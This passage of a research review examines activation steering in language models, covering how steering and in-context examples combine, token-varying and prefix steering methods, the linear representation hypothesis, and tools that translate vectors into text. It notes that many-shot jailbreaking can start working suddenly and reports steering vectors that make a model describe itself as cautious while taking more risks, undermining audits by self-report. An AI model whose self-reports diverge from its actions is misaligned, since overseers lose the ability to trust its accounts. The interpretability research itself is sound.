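| Shots | m = −1 | m = 0 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 50% |
| 16 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 36 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 64 | 88% | 98% | 99.8% |

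As in the earlier two-word example, the same change in strength can have different effects on the probability. Raising *m* from 0 to 1 adds 38 percentage points at 16 shots but less than 2 at 64. A small change in either the strength or the number of examples can therefore have a large effect near the crossover and almost none elsewhere. This matters for many-shot jailbreaking, which can start to work quite suddenly.

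### Testing the formula on persona questions

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five personas that chat models normally reject: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 questions asking whether the model would make a given statement, such as one about doing whatever it takes to get what it wants. "Yes" fits the persona for half the questions and "No" for the other half, so a model can't score well by always answering "Yes".

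They computed vectors by contrastive activation addition and added them at layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each persona, they tested every combination of 25 shot counts, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths, and averaged the probability of the matching answer over 100 random sets of examples. They then fitted the four constants *a*, *b*, γ and α to these 725 averages. To check the fit, they repeatedly left out the results for a few neighbouring strengths and predicted them from the rest.

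The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and the predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed ones. The formula also did well in other settings:

| Setting | Correlation, probabilities | Correlation, crossover points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, five personas | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-2-9B, five personas | 0.97 | 0.97 |
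| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.98 | – |
| Sentiment labels with swapped meanings | 0.96 | – |
| Traits that models already tend to claim | 0.87 | – |

Llama-3.1-8B needed more examples to adopt the narcissistic persona than the others, and small amounts of steering had less effect on that persona. This also supports the idea that examples and steering act on the same quantity, since a persona that is hard to produce with one would then probably be hard to produce with the other.

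The high correlations support the formula better than its interpretation. Bigelow and colleagues held out steering strengths but not numbers of shots, so most predictions were interpolations between strengths already in the data. Many of the averages were close to 100%, where a prediction is easy to get right. Because the formula adds the prior and the evidence, a good fit can't show which of them steering changes. In the made-up case, a strength of 1 has the same effect as raising *b* from −4 to −2 or adding any context that supplies 2 more units of evidence. The experiment does establish that, within a moderate range, the effects of examples and steering are close to additive on the log-odds scale.

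The formula fails outside that range. At large strengths in either direction, the probability of the matching answer went to about 50%, even after many examples. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct, which may not represent these concepts linearly or may have needed better vectors. The formula also describes averages, and individual prompts fit it less well. It has only two options, *c* and *c′*, so it doesn't cover a choice among several personas. The sentiment task had three labels, but the test measured only the probability of the swapped label.

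### When examples and vectors come apart

Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors for psychopathy from questions that followed various numbers of examples, and scaled the vectors to equal length. The vectors from prompts with several examples steered less well than those from a single question and answer, and pointed in a noticeably different direction. This is surprising if examples strengthen a model's belief in a concept, because one might then expect activations recorded after many examples to give an especially good vector.

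Bigelow and colleagues leave this unexplained. One possible reason is that they recorded the activations after the model had read the answer "Yes" or "No", so the examples themselves may not be the problem. Ye and colleagues got their best vectors from prompts with worked examples, but they recorded the activations at the last token before the behaviour appeared.

*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) found a difference between steering vectors and prompts that is harder to explain away. English speakers can say "gave the child the ball" or "gave the ball to the child". After reading sentences with one structure, both people and language models become more likely to use it again. The effect is stronger when the structure is unusual for the verb, as if surprise led to more learning. The same researchers had earlier found this pattern in language models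 when the sentences were in the prompt.

To test whether vectors reproduce this effect, they recorded activations at the verb after several sentences with the same verb and structure. They averaged these activations and added the result at the verb of a new sentence, with no examples in the prompt. In Llama-2-13B, vectors from layer 15 onwards moved the model's preference in the right direction for all 22 verbs. But the effect of surprise was reversed. Vectors from verbs that usually take the "to" structure shifted the preference towards it more than vectors from verbs that rarely take it.

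The vectors did contain information about surprise, since Zhou and colleagues could predict from a vector how far its example sentences had departed from the verb's usual structure. When they edited that part of the vector, the model's preference shifted by a corresponding amount. But adding the unedited vector did not make the model use this information the way reading the examples did. They recorded activations only at the verb, and the surprise may not be fully apparent until a later word, so vectors taken at that word might do better.

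This is a problem for the simple form of the belief account, because γ*N*^(1−α) depends only on the number of examples, not on how surprising each one is. A fuller Bayesian model could give surprising examples more weight, but it would still have to explain why a vector made from those examples gives a weaker push.

### A prompt as a different push at every token

Heyman and Vandeputte approach the question from the activations. Suppose a model has written a flattering reply because its prompt told it to. One can run the model on this reply twice, once with the instruction in the prompt and once without, and subtract the activations at each token *i*:

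**Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)**

Adding Δᵢ to the second run's activation at each token gives exactly the first run's activation, because Δᵢ is defined as the difference between them. In this sense, a prompt is a form of activation steering carried out by the model's own attention heads. The comparison is more informative if the Δᵢ follow a simple rule.

A prompt's changes to the activations would amount to constant steering if they all had the same direction and length. Heyman and Vandeputte consider a single direction plausible for some traits, but the lengths clearly differ. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others. The large changes tended to occur at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could go on to flatter the user or not. They saw similar variation with other traits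 and models. The changes also varied by layer, and some layers made almost no change of their own except at the first few tokens of the question.

A constant vector can't match this pattern at the layer where it acts. A vector strong enough for the branching points is too strong for the words in between. This may be one reason steering so often damages a model's other abilities.

Xiong and colleagues tested a related limit on vectors that replace examples. In their formula for an attention head, *u* = *wu′* + *b*, examples both shrink the head's existing output and add something to it. They tried each part separately in Qwen3-4B, at the tokens that are the same in every prompt:

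| Part of the formula applied | Translation | Uppercase | Reversing a list | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 67.2% | 100% | 7.8% | 79.6% |
| Shrinking only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 79.8% |
| Addition only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.9% |

Without any intervention or examples, the model scored 74.5% on the mathematics problems, so addition alone made it much worse. Function vectors also only add, yet they reached 94.5% on the uppercase task with the same model. So copying only the additive part of what the examples do, at every head, can fail even when a different addition would succeed.

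The low score for reversing a list has another cause. The model seems to need different changes at different places in the input, which one vector at a fixed position can't supply. When the researchers also intervened at the tokens of the list and of the answer, accuracy rose from 7.8% to 39.1%, close to the 43.8% that real examples gave.

### Prompt Steering Replacement

Heyman and Vandeputte built a steering method called Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR) that keeps the single direction but lets its strength vary by token:

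**h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α · max(0, w · hᵢ + k) · v**

Here *v* is the steering vector, α is again the overall steering strength, and training sets *w*, *k* and *v*. The expression in the middle scales the steering vector according to the current activation. If *w* · *hᵢ* + *k* is 3 at a full stop and −1 at the next word, then with α = 0.5 the method adds 1.5*v* at the full stop and nothing at the next word. This design is reasonable because information from an instruction reaches a token through attention, and the strength of that attention also depends on a dot product with the token's own activation.

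Training for a personality trait works as follows:

1. Ask the model 20 questions, each with five different instructions to show the trait, and collect ten replies to every combination.
2. Have judge models score the replies, and discard any that are incoherent or don't show the trait.
3. Run the model on each remaining reply with the instruction in the prompt, and record the activations as targets.
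4. Run it on the same reply without the instruction but with steering, and adjust *w*, *k* and *v* to reduce the squared difference from the targets.

An imitation can do better than the original prompt because, after the filtering in step 2, the method learns only from the occasions when the prompt worked. Heyman and Vandeputte also tried an objective that makes the reply more probable without requiring the activations to match. They trained some versions for one layer and others for all the layers together.

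They compared the methods on three traits: evil, sycophancy and making things up. To keep the comparison fair, they set each method's strength to make its replies as coherent as prompted ones. These are the average trait scores out of 100:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Constant vector trained to match activations, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
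| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to match activations, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength by token helped considerably when only one layer was steered. With every layer steered, constant vectors did nearly as well as PSR, and slightly better on the smallest model. Token-specific strength is therefore useful but not essential for matching a prompt's effect on these traits, and steering every layer made a bigger difference.

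Format instructions, such as writing in JSON or avoiding commas, were harder. Gemma-2-9B followed them 13.4% of the time with a constant vector trained for one layer, hardly more than the 11.4% without steering. The rate was 66.1% with PSR at one layer and 71.9% with PSR at all layers, compared with 85.7% with a written instruction. Part of the gap is unavoidable because five of the 12 instruction types contain a detail that changes from prompt to prompt, such as the number of sections to write. Without those five types, all-layer PSR beat prompting on three of the four models tested.

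For several types of format instruction, training barely brought the activations closer to those the prompt produces. The prompt's effect in these cases evidently doesn't lie along one direction, so the other assumption behind constant steering also fails. Training for the right output instead worked better, even though the activations no longer resembled the prompt's.

PSR has also produced some of the highest scores on the AxBench concept test. At layer 20, the all-layer version scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. The gains came from expressing the concept more strongly, but the answers were less relevant to the request. On Gemma-2-2B, relevance was 1.43 out of 2, compared with 1.76 for prompting. This fits the side effects Yang and colleagues later measured.

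### How later layers make a crude push look like a prompt

It is surprising that constant steering works at all, since it is so unlike a prompt at the layer where it acts. To investigate this, Heyman and Vandeputte measured how far each method's changes were from the prompt's changes at each layer, relative to the size of the prompt's changes. This error is 1 with no steering and would be 0 for a perfect copy.

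At the layer where single-layer methods add their vectors, the error rose above 1, so steering made the activations less like the prompt's. In later layers the error dropped below 1. In Llama-3.2-3B, a constant vector added at layer 16 had begun to produce the prompt's pattern by layer 26, with larger changes at some tokens than at others. The later layers apparently respond to the vector where it is relevant and partly cancel it elsewhere.

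All-layer PSR came much closer. From about layer 10 onwards, its activations for sycophancy were nearer to the prompt's than those produced by paraphrases of the prompt. But matching the activations does not show how the prompt produced them. All-layer PSR and all-layer constant steering both matched the prompt's activations quite well, yet their vectors at a given layer had low cosine similarity. Because training adjusts all the layers together, many different sets of vectors can produce similar activations. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore suggest that anyone studying how a prompt acts at one layer should replace its effect at that layer only and leave the prompt to act on the others.

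### Steering the first token and then stopping

A prompt is in place before the model starts writing, and nobody intervenes afterwards. Zhu and Zhu (2026) asked in *One Token Can Be Enough* whether steering could work the same way.

They began with the weighted average that a single attention head computes. Suppose the last token of a question has a weight of 1 and a value of 2, and the other tokens have a total weight of 4 and an average value of 1. Appending a prompt token with a weight of 3 and a value of 6 makes the output

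**(4 × 1 + 1 × 2 + 3 × 6) / 8 = 3**

Now remove the prompt token, and steer the last token so that its weight becomes 4 (the sum of the two weights) and its value becomes 5 (their weighted average). The output is the same:

**(4 × 1 + 4 × 5) / 8 = 3**

Zhu and Zhu proved that a vector with this effect exists if some direction changes how much attention a token receives without changing its value. The match is exact for one head and one reading token, with the other activations held fixed. Other reading tokens attend with different weights, so the same vector is usually only approximately right for them. In OLMo 3 7B, the mismatch tended to grow with the length of the prompt and the number of steered tokens. With several heads, there may be no vector that works for all of them.

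The proof suggested a simple method called prefix steering, though it doesn't show that steering can replace a prompt over a whole model. Prefix steering adds an ordinary difference-of-means vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. Zhu and Zhu tested it on two Qwen3 models and two OLMo 3 models, ranging from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Three of the five tasks were refusing harmful requests, sounding positive and being polite. The other two required a particular format for the last line of a solution to a mathematics problem.

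Steering one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with smaller drops in the model's scores on knowledge and mathematics tests. Bao and colleagues found something similar when they trained vectors for just four prompt tokens. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box, but steering was stronger on safety and on giving the answer in plain text. The plain-text result is possibly because the models tend to box their answers and an instruction doesn't easily override this.

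Zhu and Zhu tried only four strengths for ordinary steering, each ten times the one before, so some of the advantage over steering every token may come from not testing a well-chosen intermediate strength. They also found that steering one token more strongly can partly replace steering many tokens weakly. If a head gives 40% of its attention to all the steered tokens and 10% to the last prompt token, then by their formula, steering the last token alone requires about four times the strength. Of the strengths they tested, the one given by the formula matched the head's output most closely, though it did not necessarily produce the best behaviour.

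The results for mathematics are the most interesting, because the required format appears only after the model has written out its reasoning. An intervention at the start therefore affects a line that may come hundreds of tokens later. Zhu and Zhu suggest two explanations. The intervention may put the model into a lasting internal state, something like the belief in Bigelow and colleagues' account. Or it may change the first few words, and the model may then continue in a way that fits them, as when steering makes it write "Sorry" and the rest of a refusal follows.

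Their experiments do not separate these explanations, but swapping the opening words of the response could. One test would steer the last prompt token, then force the model to begin with the words it would have written without steering. If the behaviour still appeared later, the altered activations must have carried it. The reverse test would give an unsteered model the opening that the steered model wrote. If that alone produced the behaviour, a lasting state would not be needed to explain it.

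### What would separate the two accounts

The two accounts conflict less than they first seem to. Heyman and Vandeputte describe theirs as complementary to the belief account. The persona experiments measured only a one-word answer, "Yes" or "No", so they could not show how a prompt's influence varies over a long reply. Under both accounts, a vector and an instruction should also work better together than either does alone, as Heyman and Vandeputte found. Adding single-layer PSR to a written format instruction raised accuracy on Gemma-2-9B from 85.7% to 93.1%, with almost no loss of coherence. On Mistral 7B it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 85.5%, but coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5.

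The two accounts make different predictions about individual prompts. According to the belief formula, a given steering strength always changes the log-odds by the same amount, *am*. If the right amount of steering depends on the activation at each token, as the success of PSR suggests, the effect of a constant vector should vary between questions. Averaging over 100 sets of examples could hide this variation, so a fair test would estimate *a* separately for each question.

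A stricter test would compare a prompt and a vector that have equal effects on the target behaviour. In the made-up case, 16 shots without steering and 4 shots with a strength of 1 both give a probability of 50%. If examples and steering changed only the model's belief in one concept, the model should also behave the same way on unrelated questions in both conditions. Nobody seems to have run this exact comparison with examples, but Yang and colleagues found that RePS vectors reduced relevance more than written prompts did, which counts against the claim that only that belief changes.

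## What successful steering shows about a model's internal concepts

The belief account assumes that a model represents a concept such as psychopathy as a direction, and that a steering vector can point along it. Many interpretability researchers assume the same and treat successful steering as evidence for it. Unlike a probe, steering tests cause and effect. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, if pushing activations along a direction consistently changes a behaviour, this is evidence that whatever the direction represents influences the behaviour.

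The argument from steering to concepts usually runs like this:

1. A researcher finds a direction *v* from examples of a concept, such as cautious and reckless texts.
2. Adding *v* to the activations produces behaviour that fits the concept.
3. So the model uses *v* to represent the concept.

The examples used to compute *v* may differ in more than the concept, in which case *v* partly represents something else. The steered behaviour may match the concept on the researcher's chosen test but not on others. Successful steering is also not enough to conclude that a model uses *v* to represent a concept such as caution, because it tests only whether the later layers treat *v* as caution. The early layers would also have to produce activations along *v* when caution is relevant.

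The phrase "the direction for caution" is also a problem because it implies that there is only one such direction. In 2024 jacob g w, a researcher who posts on LessWrong, reported finding multiple steering vectors in one model that produce very similar behaviours.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The argument is more plausible if models represent concepts as directions in the first place. Hewitt takes his statement of this hypothesis from a 2024 note by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which divides it into two parts. Composition as addition means that a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors, so an activation for informal feedback contains a vector for feedback plus a vector for informality. Intensity as scaling means that the length of a concept's vector shows how strongly the concept is present, or how confident the model is that it is. A text that is probably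 about Monday, but might not be, should produce a shorter Monday vector than one that names the day. Together they give

**h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …**

where each *dᵢ* is a concept's direction and each *aᵢ* is its intensity. Sparse autoencoders assume the same form.

The weak version of the hypothesis is that some concepts work this way, and the strong version is that all of them do. Hewitt credits this distinction to a 2024 essay by Smith. Good evidence supports the weak version. Simple linear probes can detect many concepts, and adding vectors often has roughly the intended effect. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output vector keeps about the same meaning when they move it to most other layers.

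The strong version has known exceptions. Language models arrange the days of the week in a ring, with Monday following Sunday, so no single direction can stand for "later in the week". Hewitt gives this case little weight because a linear readout can still recover the day from its place on the ring. Other researchers found less orderly representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, but these networks are not much like language models. Hewitt wanted counterexamples from ordinary language models and ordinary steering tasks.

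### One direction for four tasks

In November 2026 he reported two experiments in which he trained steering vectors by gradient descent to make the desired responses more probable, with a penalty on how far the model's probabilities shifted overall.

The first experiment produced one direction *v* and four strengths, *α*₁ to *α*₄. Adding *v* multiplied by one of these strengths steers the model towards one of four tasks and not the other three, and each strength selects a different task. One of the tasks is to write replies with negative sentiment. A stronger push along *v* therefore gives a different behaviour rather than more of the same one.

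The second experiment produced two vectors, *v*₁ and *v*₂, which steer the model towards different tasks. Adding *v*₁ + *v*₂ steers it towards a third, unrelated task, whereas it should steer towards both of the original tasks if composition is addition.

These are striking results, but the second is less of a problem for the hypothesis than it first appears. Suppose a model has three concepts with perpendicular directions, and it shows a behaviour whenever its activation reaches 1.5 along the matching direction. Starting from an activation of zero, consider two vectors that each mix all three concepts:

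| Vector added | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Concept 3 | Behaviour shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v₁ | 2 | −2 | 1 | 1 only |
| v₂ | −2 | 2 | 1 | 2 only |
| v₁ + v₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 only |

This made-up model represents all its concepts linearly, yet it behaves as Hewitt's does, because *v*₁ steers for the first behaviour without being the direction of the first concept. So the second experiment leaves open whether Hewitt's model represents its concepts linearly. But it does show that the inference in the numbered argument fails, at least for trained vectors, because a vector can steer cleanly for a task without being the model's direction for it.

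The first experiment is harder to explain this way. As *α* rises, the amount of each concept changes at a constant rate, so a behaviour that has passed its threshold should persist at higher strengths. It could disappear if behaviours competed. For example, if two tasks had scores of 2*α* − 1 and 4*α* − 6 and the model performed only the higher-scoring one, it would perform the first at *α* = 1 (1 against −2) and the second at *α* = 3 (5 against 6). But a reply can be negative while doing most other things too, so competition is unlikely to explain the result fully. The later layers probably also respond non-linearly to the size of the added vector. That could be true even if the model's usual activations, which may never go so far along *v*, are close to linear.

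### Whether trained vectors are unnatural

Hewitt expected the objection that his vectors are artificial and so provide little evidence about the model's own concepts. The same concern about trained vectors was discussed earlier, along with Africa's defence of averaged vectors as natural.

Hewitt asks for a definition of "natural" and also doubts that adding an averaged vector is a natural intervention. He accepts that there may be a definition that excludes his counterexamples, and that some directions may be truly linear. But he thinks safety researchers should stop basing their intuitions on linearity and instead test each intervention thoroughly. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* had already pointed out in 2024 that much work on steering assumes linearity without saying so.

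That advice seems right however the argument about naturalness is resolved. Averaged vectors can be mixtures too, as White's smile vector was. But a reasonable candidate for the definition Hewitt wants is that a direction is natural to the extent that ordinary text produces activations pointing along it. Researchers can now measure something close to this with the methods at the end of this section.

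### What models say about risk and what they do

Averaged vectors also had problems in an October 2026 study of risk-taking. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song et al., 2026) examines why language models that describe themselves as bold or cautious often don't act that way. The mismatch might come from the prompts alone, since a questionnaire and a gambling task use very different ones. Steering avoids this problem because researchers can add the same vector at the same strength in both situations.

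They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Two tasks measured behaviour. In one the model decides how many cards to turn over, and in the other how far to pump up a balloon, and going further brings more reward and a greater risk of loss. Two questionnaires measured self-report, one about risky activities and the other about personality in general. The nine methods for computing vectors fell into four groups, according to where the vectors came from:

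- instructions about the task, such as to turn over as many cards as possible
- the model's own choices, by comparing its activations on card layouts where it would turn over many cards and few
- descriptions of a person who takes risks, such as one who puts a lot of money into a speculative stock
- profiles based on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as being outgoing, which never mention risk

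For each vector, Kocielnik and colleagues measured the difference between adding it and subtracting it. They divided this by the standard deviation of the same measurement for random directions, and counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 of these units from the random average, in the intended direction. These are the median effects:

| Source of the vector | Effect on choices | Effect on questionnaire answers |
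|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 33.4 (risk), 6.9 (personality) |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of the 40 behaviour tests. They made a model call itself a risk-taker without making it take risks, even at higher strengths. These vectors would have seemed to be the model's direction for risk-taking if they had been tested only on questionnaires. The same doubt applies to the persona experiments of Bigelow and colleagues, which measured only whether a model agreed with statements about what it would do.

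The vectors from the model's own choices had very large effects on choices, but they don't seem to represent risk-taking in general either. They kept only 7% of their effect on the other task. Layouts where the model turns over many cards are probably safer, so a vector from the card task may largely encode that the cards look good.

That leaves the task instructions, which changed both choices and self-descriptions. Kocielnik and colleagues suspected that these vectors had picked up something simpler than risk. They computed 12 "shortcut" directions for things such as large quantities, task wording and answer format, and removed them from the steering vectors with the formula

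**v → v − (v · q₁)q₁ − (v · q₂)q₂ − …**

where the *qᵢ* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that together cover the shortcuts. After this, the instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on choices and no longer passed the threshold at any strength. Most of the loss came from removing quantity. To a large extent, a vector meant to represent taking risks had represented big numbers. The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74%.

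### Separate directions that meet later

The vectors that changed the models' choices were nearly at right angles to those that changed their self-descriptions. The two kinds of choice vector kept 97% and 92% of their effects after everything they shared with the self-description vectors was removed. So no single direction in these models seems to underlie both what they say about risk and what they do. Kocielnik and colleagues tested only one trait and only single decisions, so it isn't clear how far this applies to other traits or long tasks.

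The researchers also found that several directions can produce the same outcome. The instruction vectors and the own-choice vectors kept about 92% of their effects on choices after the researchers removed from each group whatever it shared with the other. But the effects fell to 61% for the instruction vectors and 40% for the own-choice vectors when the researchers also removed the other group's directions from the model's activations at every layer and token. Apparently the two kinds of vector start as different directions but come to depend on some of the same later computation. This would help to explain how quite different vectors can steer a model to similar behaviour, and why a successful vector needn't be the direction that the model normally uses.

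In a final experiment, the researchers mixed a behaviour vector *B* with a self-report vector *S*:

**v = (1 − β)B ± βS, rescaled to length 1**

Choices and self-descriptions moved in the same direction in 91% of cases with a plus sign, and in opposite directions in 77% of cases with a minus sign. The minus-sign figure ranged from 69% to 89% across models. In these cases, a model could report more caution while taking more risk. Raising *β* from 0.3 to 0.7 made such contradictions more common but weakened the effect on choices.

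This is a problem for anyone who audits a model by asking about its attitudes. Composition as addition also worked fairly well here, since the sum of two vectors usually had the effects of both, unlike the sum in Hewitt's experiment. Hewitt trained his vectors to produce an exception, while Kocielnik and colleagues chose theirs because each had a strong effect on one outcome and little on the other. Vectors can evidently combine as the hypothesis predicts, but researchers need to check each pair.

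### Translating an activation into words

In all of these experiments, researchers inferred what a vector meant from the data they had used to make it or from what the steered model did. Since May 2026 they have also been able to translate vectors into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two networks as a pair, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer, *V*, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a short description. The reconstructor, *R*, contains only the model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, and turns the description back into an activation. Training reduces the error of the round trip:

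**loss = average of |h − R(V(h))|²**

The researchers compare this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activation *h̄*:

**variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of |h − h̄|²)**

The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.7 means that the descriptions give 70% less squared error than guessing the average would.

The loss doesn't require descriptions to be readable or true, so the two networks could develop a private code. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both networks on another model's summaries of the text before each activation, and penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. The descriptions stayed readable and became more informative during training, but they contain false details. For a passage about a historical dynasty, for example, a description may name a king the passage doesn't mention. The general theme is usually right,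 and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used steering to check one description. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which a man sees a carrot and has to "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the description suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and computed

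**Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description)**

Adding Δ at the line break with high enough strength stopped the model from ending the line with "rabbit" and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings.

This is better evidence than ordinary steering because the researchers wrote down what the vector should mean before they saw what it did. Still, it worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". The failures may have occurred because the plan is spread over several tokens, matters more at another layer, or was badly reproduced by the reconstructor. *VERS* (2026) turns the same procedure into a steering method for reasoning models. It edits the descriptions of activations from one piece of reasoning, converts the change into a single fixed direction, and adds that direction at paragraph breaks.

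### Reading sums and differences

A steering vector is usually a difference between activations, and the verbalizer trains only on whole activations, so it might make nothing of one. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with the kind of analogies that Mikolov and colleagues used for word vectors. For "Paris is to France as Tokyo is to Japan", they would compute

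**h(France) + h(Tokyo) − h(Paris)**

and check whether the description mentions Japan. They built about 30,000 such combinations for each of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

When activations were taken at the words themselves, the descriptions named the target 80–87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The target still appeared in 77–82% of descriptions for analogies where the third word's activation never brought it up alone, so the result isn't explained just by the verbalizer associating Tokyo with Japan. For simple relations between words, then, concepts compose by addition rather well. The result was much weaker at most of the later tokens, where steering vectors often come from, and it doesn't show that the model itself would act on these sums.

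### Finding text that activates a direction

A description is hard to check, because someone has to judge whether it is right. In November 2026 De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, introduced a method with a built-in test. They trained a copy of Qwen3.6-27B to take any direction *v* and write a text that makes the original model's activations point along *v*. The score for a text is its best cosine similarity with *v* at any token:

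**score = max over tokens i of cos(v, hᵢ)**

Anyone can verify the result by running the original model on the text and measuring the score. The network was trained first on pairs of directions and texts, then by reinforcement learning, with this score minus a small length penalty as the reward. The training required no labels and included no steering vectors.

To see whether such texts reveal what a steering vector is about, the researchers gave a judge model eight of them and asked it to choose the vector's concept from ten options. They used 334 difference-of-means vectors for AxBench concepts and 119 vectors for personas and opinions, trained by bi-directional preference optimization:

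| What the judge saw | Difference-of-means vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Texts written to activate the vector | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Best matches from 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Answers from the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Real texts that express the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The new method and the autoencoder worked about equally well, and both worked far better than searching existing text. For the difference-of-means vectors, both revealed the concept more often than the steered model's own answers did.

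These figures supply some of the evidence that steering leaves out, because this method shows what text produces a direction, whereas steering shows what text results from adding it. When both texts are about the same concept, there is more reason to say that the model uses the direction to represent it. Most of the trained vectors pointed at least roughly towards the activations produced by text about the right behaviour, so gradient descent doesn't generally find directions unrelated to the model's ordinary ones. This is relevant to the dispute over naturalness, but the two columns can't settle which kind of vector is more natural, because they cover different concepts.

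The test is lenient because a judge choosing among ten options can pick the right concept even if the vector also encodes other things, so White's smile vector might well have passed. The method also fails for some directions: for 6.5% of a sample of autoencoder features, none of 64 attempts produced a text that activated the feature. The texts it does produce are less varied than real examples, so they may show only part of what a direction responds to.

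A test with sparse autoencoders gave a much more negative result. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla decomposed steering vectors for 950 concepts into the features of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B. If a vector encodes its concept, the feature for that concept should be prominent. It was among the top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance, for all four steering methods and all five layers. Shukla treats this as a failed test of the linear representation hypothesis. But De Schamphelaere and colleagues could usually recover the concept from difference-of-means vectors for many of the same AxBench concepts, though in a much larger model. The vectors may therefore contain the information in a form that doesn't match the autoencoder's features. The autoencoder learned those features from whole activations, and their labels are guesses by people or models.

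Both of the newer tools rescale a vector to a fixed length before reading it, so they would give the same kind of reading for a vector like Hewitt's at all four strengths, even though the model behaves differently at each. A better check would be to read the steered activation, *h* + *αv*, at the strength the researcher plans to use, because the direction of that activation changes with *α*.

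## Why the same vector works on some inputs and fails on others

Most of the results so far are averages over many inputs, and an average can hide a lot of failures. Suppose a researcher tests a vector meant to make a model more honest on ten questions. The vector shifts the model 2 units towards the honest answer on six of them and 1 unit away from it on the other four. The average shift is (6 × 2 − 4 × 1)/10 = +0.8, which looks like a modest success. A vector that shifted the model by +0.8 on every question would have the same average but be much more dependable.

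### Steerability

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed that this happens often. They used questions with two possible answers and measured

**m = score of the answer that shows the behaviour − score of the other answer**

These are the scores that the model turns into probabilities, so *m* is the log-odds between the two answers. When *m* is +2, the target answer gets 88% of the two answers' combined probability.

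They measured *m* at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the input's steerability. Because the seven strengths average zero, it equals

**steerability = Σ α · m(α) / Σ α²**

If *m* rises steadily from −3 at the lowest strength to +3 at the highest, steerability is 2. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable. A dataset's steerability is the average slope across its inputs, so it can hide failures, as the +0.8 above did.

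This slope is the constant *a* in the belief formula of Bigelow and colleagues, and it turns out to differ greatly between inputs.

Steering pushes the model away from the target answer on an anti-steerable input, but the push may be too small to change the model's answer. If steering lowers *m* from +5 to +4, the model still prefers the target answer with 98% probability. The shares of anti-steerable inputs below include such cases, so the share of answers that changed will be smaller.

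### Forty behaviours in two models

Tan and colleagues tested vectors from contrastive activation addition on 40 datasets, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Most of the datasets came from a collection of questions that a language model wrote about a chatbot's attitudes and personality, such as whether it would accept a change to its goals.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and every dataset contained some anti-steerable inputs. Most inputs formed a single cluster with high steerability when the behaviour was willingness to accept a neutral new goal, but they formed two clusters when it was preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. In several datasets almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. For some behaviours, steering barely affected the typical input. A poor choice of layer doesn't explain this, because a new search over layers for the worst datasets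 picked the same layer.

Part of the explanation is a superficial bias towards particular answer labels. The researchers randomised whether A or B marked the answer showing the behaviour, so that the vector would not simply encode a letter. Steering still worked better when the target answer was B in the dataset on accepting a neutral goal, and when it was A in the dataset on the model's awareness of being a language model. Where the answers were "Yes" and "No", vectors generally pushed more easily towards "Yes". These biases accounted for much of the variation between inputs in some datasets but very little in others.

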